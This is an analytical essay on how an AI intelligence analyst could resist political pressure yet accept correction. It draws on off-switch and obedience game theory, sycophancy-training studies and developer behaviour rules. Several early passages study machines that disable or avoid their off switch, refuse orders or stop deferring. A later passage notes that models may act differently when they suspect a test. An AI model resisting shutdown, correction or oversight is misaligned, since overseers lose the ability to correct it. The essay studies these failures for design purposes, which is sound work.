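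They also give a formula for people who err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with average *μ* and variance *σ*², then

incentive to wait = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*.

Here *r* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and *c* is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when the person has good judgment. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has neither reason to wait, since it knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

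*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates a preference to the robot. When the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its information warrants is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself, and an AI intelligence analyst has many other sources.

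### When disobedience helps

A machine that always obeys will carry out bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from a person who usually, but not always, chooses well. The robot uses these orders to estimate how much the person cares about various features of each outcome. It then takes the action that is best according to that estimate, even if the latest order was different.

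"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders, and acts on its best estimate of them, does at least as well on average as one that obeys blindly, provided its model of the person is correct. Blind obedience is best only if the person never errs. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. Its advantage over blind obedience is largest when the person errs often, though it also learns more slowly from such a person.

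The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten features, a robot that was missing some of them disobeyed more often than it should have, because it treated orders that served the missing features as mistakes. It could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to give a robot too many features rather than too few.

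An AI analyst can lack information in the same way. Suppose a minister keeps asking it to look again at a particular port because of a secret agreement the analyst doesn't know about. The requests will look irrational, and an analyst that learns from them may conclude that the minister is a poor judge.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks each order separately to see whether any set of preferences in its model could explain it. If many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulation, the test removed much of the harm from missing features and did no long-run harm when none were missing. It works with a simple method of estimating preferences that assumes a person's first order is right. The theoretically best method does not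 assume this and is also more sensitive to errors about how rational the person is.

### Errors that remove the reason to defer

A machine may pass such a test and still be faulty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one wrong sign in a machine's formula can remove its reason to obey. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the rest. Only the person knows which case applies. Nine machines in ten have the correct formula. The tenth has a plus where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

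The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because even the lower figure is more than 1. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, an average of 2.5 per case, which is more than the person can gain even if everything else goes perfectly.

Adding an off switch does not help. The machine treats an order to shut down as evidence about which case it is in, just as the theory of deference requires. But it believes in both cases that the risky action is worth more than shutting down, so no order can give it a reason to stop.

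Carey then tries some repairs. If engineers hard-wire the machine to obey the switch, the person can do reasonably well, with an average gain of 0.9, but only if the machine cannot avoid the situation in which the switch works. A faulty machine that can avoid that situation will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine shut itself down for no reason. Compensating the machine for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down should make it indifferent, but then even the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it.

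The trial period can fail too. In another of Carey's examples, a machine cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as the same action. It sees the person choose that action repeatedly, predicts every choice correctly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

The earlier theorems are still valid, but they assume that the machine's starting beliefs and formula are correct. An off switch is meant for cases where they are not. Carey therefore recommends putting the shutdown mechanism in a small, simple module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is full of mistakes.

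An AI analyst would have the same kind of fault if its training had taught it to treat every objection from a minister as pressure. It would then keep its judgment however many sound objections ministers raised.

Another objection applies even without a programming error. If a machine defers because people know something about its aims that it does not, its best plan may be to learn that from them. *Updated deference* points out that it would then "have no further reason to 'defer'". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces this objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised it against the Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the off-switch and obedience papers. In the post's example, a machine intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which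 colour that is. People could tell it the colour, but nothing they said would stop it from making paperclips, because it has no doubts about that part of its goal.

A machine's refusal to defer does no harm if it has learned everything relevant, since it will do what people want anyway, but it is dangerous if the machine wrongly believes it has. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if a person's action would be best under two different goals, observing it cannot make the machine certain which goal is right, even if the person never errs. A machine can therefore learn all that a person's behaviour reveals and still not know what the person wants. *Updated deference is not a strong argument* defends building in uncertainty about aims against the objection that the machine may still refuse to defer, though it allows that the approach may have other difficulties that nobody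 can resolve.

The objection is weaker for questions of fact, because officials keep learning new things. An analyst that has absorbed everything its minister knows may still need to listen later, but it can wrongly conclude that the minister has nothing more to tell it.

### From preferences to facts

These models concern what people want, while an intelligence analyst mostly reports what is true. In the off-switch game, the person is the authority on *U* because *U* measures the person's own preferences. A minister is not an authority in this way on whether Venezuela directs a gang, and the analyst would have to learn from experience how accurate the minister's opinions are.

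In the models, the machine and the person also want the same outcome, so the person gives bad orders only by mistake. But a minister may knowingly press for a false finding because it would help in a vote or a court case. An agency also has many principals, who may want incompatible things, while each model has only one.

Disputes about facts are easier to resolve than disputes about preferences in one respect, because an inspection, a captured archive or the passage of time sometimes lets an outsider tell who was right without relying on either side's word. In these models, neither the robot nor anyone else can check a person's preferences that way.

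The case for accepting an off switch still largely holds when the question is one of fact rather than preference. Whether to keep running a model, act on its report or retrain it depends partly on what risks the agency is willing to take, and its officials have authority over that. They may be wrong that the model is slanted, but they are responsible for what happens if it is. The off-switch result therefore gives the analyst some reason to let officials stop it, but no reason to change an estimate from 20 per cent to whatever figure a minister prefers.

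### A dispute that confidence cannot settle

An analyst may still have good reason to give way on a fact if its critic is more often right when they disagree. Suppose an AI analyst and the head of its agency disagree about yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. In each dispute the analyst is 90 per cent sure of its answer, but it is right only 40 per cent of the time. Over 100 disputes, standing firm would give 40 right answers and giving way would give 60. Judging by its own confidence, the analyst would expect 90 right answers from standing firm and only 10 from giving way.

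An analyst that should give way in disputes could still look very well calibrated. Suppose it makes 1,000 judgments, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 900 are right. The head of the agency knows the subject well and disputes 60 of the 100 wrong judgments but only 40 of the 900 right ones. The analyst is then perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 judgments but right in only 40 of the 100 disputes. If it gave way in every dispute, it would finish with 920 right answers instead of 900.

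The analyst would be wrong to stay 90 per cent confident after hearing the objection. Because this critic is 13.5 times as likely to dispute a wrong judgment as a right one, the objection should reduce the odds that the analyst is right from 9:1 to 2:3, a probability of 40 per cent.

To find the figure of 13.5, the analyst needs an independent record of how earlier disputes turned out. It cannot get the figure from its own confidence, which was 90 per cent both in the disputes it won and in those it lost. Scoring old disputes against its own conclusions would not work either, as Elga's horse-racing example showed.

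With a different critic, yielding would be a bad mistake. If the critic were only three times as likely to dispute a wrong judgment as a right one, the analyst would be right in 75 per cent of disputes, and yielding would lower accuracy in those disputes by 50 percentage points. If the critic were nine times as likely, each side would be right half of the time, as in a disagreement between equals. Yielding to a minister whose objections carry no information would lower accuracy by 80 points.

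This example also counts against the compromise of having an analyst accept correction unless it is very sure. If the threshold were 85 per cent, the analyst in the example would resist in all 100 disputes, including the 60 in which it was wrong. Such a rule cannot protect against an analyst's overconfidence because it relies on the analyst's confidence.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published for its Claude models, rules out that compromise. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". It places this above Claude's other ethical principles for the current period of AI development, because training is imperfect and could unintentionally give a model harmful values or mistaken views.

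In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it does not want blind obedience, even to itself. But Claude should not work against "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop. Claude may object strongly through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in a project it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would. It may not resist correction through lies, sabotage or escape from Anthropic's control.

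The constitution also distinguishes objecting from resisting in everyday work. If a user wants a program repaired in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to repair it the user's way, because the decision belongs to the user. That reasoning would not justify giving a minister a false estimate, since a minister has no such authority over what the evidence supports. The constitution also lists honesty among Claude's ethical requirements.

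These rules may not cover the model an agency buys. Askell and colleagues wrote them for Anthropic's general-access models and note that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit them.

OpenAI relies more on ranking the people who may give instructions. It revised its *Model Spec*, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reported that the revision added a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown.

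OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

An agency that built an analyst on an OpenAI model would probably count as the developer, and a minister who consulted the analyst would probably count as a user. The agency could then forbid the analyst to change a finding on a minister's word alone. That would protect the findings from pressure by the minister, but not from pressure by a politicized agency. The honesty principle might offer some protection against the agency, since it requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge and uncertainty.

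The *Model Spec* also deals with requests to reconsider. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In January, ChatGPT had wrongly treated a true premise about the Caracas raid as false. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October version with its predecessor line by line. He found the two similar in philosophy and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An objection that could be either political pressure or a real correction is one such case.

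Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The ban on hidden reasoning would matter particularly for an analyst, which could resist correction most easily by concealing why it had discounted a report. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft aims to keep people in meaningful control and will guide model development from 2027. The draft therefore doesn't show how Microsoft's models behaved in 2026.

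Even a finished rule is only evidence of what a developer wants. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly warned that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it. A government that adopted any of these rules would also have to decide who has authority under it. If a new intelligence director orders an analyst retrained a week after it contradicts the president, Anthropic's phrase "appropriately sanctioned humans" does not settle whether the director's approval is enough.

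## How to build an analyst that resists pressure and accepts correction

Disputes over who may retrain an AI analyst will be rarer if the analyst corrects its judgments when someone gives it good reason. Training can make a model better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. But the right response to an objection also depends on how reliable the objector is, and the objection alone isn't enough to establish that. So an agency also needs records of earlier disputes and people who can still judge the analyst's work.

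### Training on good and bad persuasion

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced the idea of training a model both to resist persuasion toward wrong answers and to accept persuasion toward right ones. The researchers had two small models argue about trivia questions for up to four turns. They generated several replies at each turn, so each question produced a tree of conversations. Each reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then paired replies to the same message that gave different answers, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. In half of the pairs the better reply kept a right answer, and in the other half it gave up a wrong one.

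The table shows how Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion parameters, then responded to persuasion.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained only to resist kept fewer right answers than the untrained one, probably because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer at all.

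Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict, 96 per cent of the time, whether a smaller model with the balanced training would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. It adopted whichever answer it rated more plausible. That works for trivia, where plausible answers are usually true, but a model that used this method would have rejected the first reports of the raid on Caracas. It would also accept a forgery that fitted its expectations.

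Later methods try to teach a model what should count as a reason to change its answer. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Fox and colleagues (2026) split the training reward into five parts to reward a model separately for resisting pressure and for following the information it is given. On a standard test, this reduced one kind of sycophancy that the training had not included by up to 17 percentage points, but that figure measures only resistance to pressure.

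Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that rewarding both resistance and updating is not enough. The usual training examples vary the form of the message, such as whether it is a bare assertion or gives reasons, but the right reply never depends on whether the source is reliable. A model therefore can't learn to tell good sources from bad ones. When they trained Qwen2.5 this way with no emphasis on updating, it never accepted a correction from a reliable source, and it rejected 85 per cent of corrections from a source no better than chance. With the heaviest emphasis on updating, it accepted 97 per cent of corrections from the reliable source and rejected none from the unreliable one. Before this training, it had accepted 67 per cent and rejected 52 per cent respectively, so the training had removed some of its ability to tell the two sources apart.

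The researchers then stated the source's reliability in each example. The model was supposed to change its answer only if the source's reliability exceeded the model's confidence in that answer. A source that is right 75 per cent of the time should overturn an answer held with 70 per cent confidence but not one held with 80 per cent. After training, the model decided correctly whether to change its answer 84 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent. It also learned to ignore rank, keeping its answer in 85 per cent of cases when a "senior expert" was right only 50 per cent of the time. It still kept its answers slightly too often, requiring the source to be about 10 percentage points more reliable than it should have.

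However, the trained model relies on whatever figure the message contains, not on a separately audited record. An aide could sway it by writing that the minister's source is right 95 per cent of the time. To prevent this, an agency would have to remove such figures from incoming messages and supply its own.

A method that needs no training has a similar weakness. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has the model mark which words in its prompt are pressure and which are information. The system then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. When a user's wrong claim arrived together with information that contradicted the model's answer, this method improved updating by 13.2 points over the best prompt. But if the model mistook a true correction for pressure, the system would make it attend to that correction even less.

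### Recording the judgment before anyone objects

Giving a model room to reason before it replies helps it find its own mistakes, as Lee's experiment with longer replies showed. Directing that reasoning also helps. *SWAY* (2026) reports that six models leaned towards the assumptions in a user's wording in moral judgments, preferences and debates. Counterfactual reasoning, or asking what would follow if things were otherwise, brought this lean close to zero in most cases, while a plain instruction sometimes made it worse. The models still responded to genuine evidence, but the best balance between resisting wording and accepting evidence is still an open question.

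Reasoning that starts after a complaint may already be biased by it. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, therefore had Google's Gemini models write a private record before they read the user's reply. For each main claim in its work, the model noted its confidence and the checks it had made. It then followed a simple rule:

- If it was confident and the complaint was vague, it kept its work and asked what exactly was wrong.
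- If it was confident and the complaint was specific, it checked the point and changed its work only if the check found an error.
- If it was unsure and the complaint was vague, it asked a question before changing anything.
- If it was unsure and the complaint was specific, it fixed that point and left the rest alone.

Bui tested this on professional reports and calculations, which are closer to an assessment than a quiz is. Without a record, five Gemini models spoiled 54.7 per cent of the sound drafts that a user wrongly criticised. When they wrote one before reading the complaint, they spoiled 12 per cent, and they still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts after a valid correction, compared with 24 without a record. When they wrote the same record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 45.3 per cent, so most of the benefit came from writing it beforehand.

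The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, gained nothing in that test. It spoiled none of its 15 sound drafts without a record and one with a record, though the method did help it review code. The record can also preserve a bad first guess. On financial questions, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and holding on to it made them less accurate when the user offered a helpful hint. Models without tools to check their claims tended to fill the record with phrases such as "checked manually". An AI analyst should therefore write its record after examining its sources and mark which claims it has only assumed.

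An intelligence assessment can also list the signs that would change its judgment and give a likelihood ratio for each, though Bui did not test this. Suppose that in September 1973 Israel's analysts had put the chance of war at 10 per cent and written down that Soviet families would be five times as likely to leave Egypt and Syria before a war as at other times. When the families left, the estimate would have risen to 36 per cent. The analysts could still have disputed the ratio, but they would have had to do so openly, instead of finding an innocent explanation after the families had left.

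Such a list can do harm if the analyst treats it as complete, because the most important evidence may be something nobody thought to list. A forger who saw the list would also know exactly what to forge. An agency could withhold the ratios from the principals who read the assessment, though that would make the assessment less open.

### Tests that count both kinds of mistake

An agency choosing a model should consider both how often it abandons right answers under pressure and how often it corrects wrong ones. Lee found that the open model OLMo-2 never abandoned a right answer when it had to reply at once, so it would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test of sycophancy, but it never corrected a wrong answer either. When it could reason first, it abandoned some right answers and corrected some wrong ones.

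Bui averages the share of right answers that a model keeps and the share of wrong answers that it corrects. A model that never changes its answer scores 50 per cent, as does one that always gives in, so doing well on only one measure doesn't earn a high score. On hard academic questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71.6 per cent without a prior record and 79.0 per cent with one. Telling the models to be more stubborn made them resist wrong hints only by making them reject more of the right ones.

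*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* presents each test question in six versions, including one that combines a false claim with good information, as ministers' messages often will. An agency would also need versions in which the information is misleading and the minister is right, and versions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Even a thorough test only measures skill at its own questions, most of which still have answers that somebody can look up.

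A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A test that only asks "are you sure?" about a trivia question is very different from a message from a minister's office, and a model may have learned to resist the first but yield to the second. An agency could send test objections through the ordinary channels, using settled cases with the names and dates changed, and compare the results with how the analyst handles real disputes. If the results differed much, the agency should rely on those from the real disputes.

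### A log of what each objection contained

To make that comparison, the agency has to record the real disputes. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the alternatives an analyst considered and the doubts about sources seldom accompany the finished assessment. It proposes that agencies make a searchable, auditable log of this work their main product. Pfaff also recommends audit logs, and wants analysts to mark which parts of an assessment an AI wrote and describe the prompts they used.

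For correction, the most useful thing the log could record is what each objection added. Ma and colleagues needed only two categories, messages that apply pressure and messages that provide information, but real disputes need at least four: a bare objection, a question, a claim about evidence the analyst has not seen, and evidence it can examine. The log would give each item an identifier, so that the analyst could recognise a claim that a minister had repeated five times and count it once.

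The analyst should not make these entries alone, because an overconfident analyst may file good evidence under "bare objection". A person or a second model could sort the messages without knowing what the analyst had concluded. The entries must also distinguish the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself, so that the log does not treat pressure as evidence. In Bui's longer coding sessions, models sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later record as though they had verified it.

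### A minister who insists, asks and then brings a document

In an invented case, a minister believes a foreign government is flying drones to a rebel group. Before looking at satellite images, the AI analyst put the probability at 33 per cent, or odds of 1 to 2. The images showed no cargo flights at the rebels' airstrip. The analyst assumed that if there were flights, the images would fail to show them 25 per cent of the time, so it lowered its estimate to 11 per cent. It recorded all of this before sending its assessment.

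| What the minister does | What the analyst should do | Effect on the odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists that everyone knows about the drones | Keep the estimate and ask which part is wrong | None | 11% |
| Asks whether anyone looked at night | Check the images and correct its assumption | From 1:8 to 2:5 | 29% |
| Supplies a cargo list that mentions drones | Obtain the original, allow for forgery and update | From 2:5 to 2:1 | 67% |

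The minister has said the same thing in public for months and would say it whether or not it was true, so the first message has a likelihood ratio of 1. The analyst should say politely that it is keeping its estimate, summarise its reasons in a few lines, and ask what the minister's belief is based on.

The question about night flights exposes a mistake, although it contains no evidence about drones either. The analyst checks and finds that every image was taken in daytime. It now thinks the images would miss real flights 80 per cent of the time, so the lack of visible flights is much weaker evidence than it had assumed, and the analyst raises its estimate to 29 per cent. It should say that the question prompted the change, recommend night-time surveillance, and recheck every other judgment that relied on the same images, including judgments the minister likes.

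An aide then forwards the cargo list. The analyst should get the original from the service that collected it. Suppose the analyst judges that such a list would turn up 40 per cent of the time if the government were supplying drones and 8 per cent if it were not, and that forgeries would make up half of that 8 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 5, and the estimate becomes 67 per cent, which American analysts would call "likely". The analyst should refuse if the minister then asks for the word "certain".

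A sycophantic analyst would have changed its estimate at the first message, and a stubborn one would still be at 11 per cent. If someone later proves that the list was a forgery, the analyst should go back to 29 per cent, not to 11, because the minister was still right about the images.

### Second opinions from other makers' models

A mistake like the one about the images may go unnoticed unless a second reader looks for it. Pfaff recommends that agencies use several AI models together with human judgment, so that their analysts do not all converge on one answer. She gives no data on how well this works, but a rough calculation is possible.

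Suppose two models each get 20 of every 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the second would correctly answer 16 of the 20 questions that the first got wrong, and their disagreement would expose those mistakes. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.40, the average researchers found between small models from different companies, disagreement would expose about 10. At 0.68, the figure for copies of one model, it would expose about 5. A model from another company would therefore expose about twice as many of the first model's mistakes as a second copy would.

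The second model would also raise one false alarm for every mistake it exposed, because each model would be wrong on the same number of questions that the other got right. A human analyst could therefore use disagreements to decide which questions to check, but not which model to believe. Agreement between the models proves little about a slant that both makers share, which only the audits for hidden bias might find.

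The models must answer separately before they see each other's answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a model usually adopted another model's answer if it saw that answer first, even when it would have answered differently alone. When a strong model and a weak one held a discussion, the result depended on which spoke first. In the worse order, the strong model's performance fell most of the way to the weak model's. Training models both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion removed most of this effect.

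### Keeping score of past disputes

An agency could decide whom to believe by checking who had been right in earlier disputes. The record would supply the reliability figures that Yang and Yeung's model needs and that no one should take from the sender. But it takes many disputes to learn much. Suppose a critic is really right in a share *p* of disputes with the analyst, and the agency wants to tell this from an even split. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of disputes it needs is about

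((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))².

A critic who is right 60 per cent of the time would stand out from chance after about 190 disputes. An agency that settled 20 disputes a year with that critic would need more than nine years, and by then both the minister and the model would have long since been replaced. A critic who is right 70 per cent of the time would stand out after about 47 disputes, and one who is right 55 per cent of the time only after about 780.

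The agency can shorten the wait by pooling disputes from many officials, but then it learns about officials in general rather than this minister. It can also test each new version of the model on old disputes. That works only if the new version has not learned the outcomes from its training data, and it is more likely not to have learned them if the disputes stayed secret.

Even a short record of disputes is useful. The agency could start by treating each critic as the analyst's equal, as though the two had already had 20 disputes and won ten each. If the critic then won 14 of the first 20 real disputes, the estimate of the critic's win rate would be 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. The analyst would then give the critic's objections a little more weight, without waiting for proof.

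The record includes only disputes that someone can settle, and these may be the easier ones. A calculating official could also build up a good record with many small, safe corrections, then use it to get one important false claim accepted. Scoring disputes separately by subject and importance would make this harder but leave even fewer disputes in each category.

### People who can still correct the analyst

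All these remedies assume that somebody can tell when the AI analyst is wrong, which may become harder. Ministers already delegate interpretation to the service, as Martin describes, and have never had practice at it themselves. If the service's human analysts in turn delegate interpretation to an AI, they may lose the practice they need to judge its work.

Pfaff regards generative AI as a co-author of analysts' reasoning because it influences how they frame a problem before they reach a conclusion. She expects junior analysts to have fewer of the conversations with mentors that teach them to think, and busy analysts to accept AI text uncritically. Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, warns in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital systems that reward speed make it harder to sustain deep understanding and restraint, and that the damage seldom appears as an immediate error. Both argue from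 professional experience rather than measurements.

Experiments support part of their concern. In *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, 35 per cent of answers without AI were "I don't know", compared with 1 per cent when the advice appeared automatically. When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they could have found for themselves. Paying for accuracy made people rely on the AI less and overrule it more often. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right, as an agency would hope its analyst's advice would be.

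The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. An agency should therefore also make it as easy to change an AI draft as to approve it.

Military training may reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary information. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to this bias. The result is encouraging for intelligence officers, who also train to make judgments under uncertainty, but the study did not follow anyone through years of daily AI use.

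Whether long use of AI erodes skill is less certain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known case, in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before AI became routine in their clinics and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The doctors also did not find significantly fewer advanced growths, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of studies in which people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access to it.

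*The Capability Transfer* explains how skill could decline without anyone making a mistake. If the AI is usually right, deferring to it is sensible each time, but people who always defer never get the practice that builds expertise. An agency could counter this by having analysts write their own estimate before they see the AI's. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that deciding first reduces overreliance. Similarly, Bui's models did better when they recorded their judgment before reading a complaint. The agency could also reserve some assessments for people working without AI. Both measures take time, and most agencies buy AI to save time, so managers under pressure will be tempted to drop them.

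### Assessments that return as confirmation

Even skilled reviewers can be misled if the AI's earlier work comes back to them looking like independent evidence. Suppose an AI analyst gives a claim a 20 per cent chance, and a report from a single agent, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raises it to 50 per cent. The analyst's assessment goes to a partner country's intelligence service, whose own AI summarises it. A few months later the summary arrives as the partner's view that the claim may well be true. If the analyst treats this as an independent report of the same quality, its estimate rises to 80 per cent, even though the same agent is still the only source.

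Human analysts built the 2002 Iraq estimate from their own earlier publications. An AI can make the same mistake more easily, because it writes far more text and rewords what it repeats, so two versions of one claim no longer look alike. Pfaff observes that a model can re-enter analysts' reasoning repeatedly, influencing how their thinking develops as well as their individual judgments. Old assessments may also end up in a later model's training data without any label showing who wrote them.

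The remedy is to trace every claim to its original report and count each origin once. An assessment can help a later analyst find that report but should add nothing to the report's weight. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) similarly urges investigators to treat a language model as a source that needs validation, not as a producer of validated findings. Labels work well inside one agency's archive but less well once a partner service, a journalist or a minister's speech has repeated the claim without them. An analyst that can't find where a claim began should therefore assume that it may already have counted that claim.

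### Whether a channel for correction lets politics in

Critics of this approach can object that a channel for correcting the analyst could also be used to politicize its work. A politicized office could send the analyst only the documents that suit it, question only the findings it dislikes, and put its own people in charge of the log. An analyst that accepted nothing from its principals would at least be safe from such manipulation.

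An analyst closed to all correction would not be safe for long, because a leader who could not persuade it could have it retrained or replaced. Meanwhile, it would miss every true correction, including the one about the night flights. A well-designed channel accepts only questions and evidence, not conclusions. Each entry records who sent the item, what weight the analyst gave it and how far the estimate moved, so a cleared reviewer can repeat the calculation and challenge any step. As Davis advised human analysts, answering the analytic part of a complaint exposes any purely political demand that remains.

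The channel can also correct for one-sided questions. Each time a minister challenges a finding, a reviewer could pick an unchallenged finding at random and question it just as hard. Over time this would expose errors that favour the policy as well as those that run against it. It would not reveal documents that an office had withheld.

Secrecy weakens this defence most. A minister may say that the decisive source is too sensitive for the analyst, or show the document only to a reviewer the minister has chosen. The analyst can report one figure with the secret claim and one without it, but readers can't tell which to trust unless someone independent has seen the evidence. The minister would have to be unable to block that person's access or dismiss them. In the Venezuelan case, the office that asked for a rewrite could also dismiss the head of the council. Inspectors general and legislative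 committees are more independent, but an American president can dismiss inspectors general and has considerable control over what the committees may see. The log will still record what happened, but historians may be the only people who get to read it.
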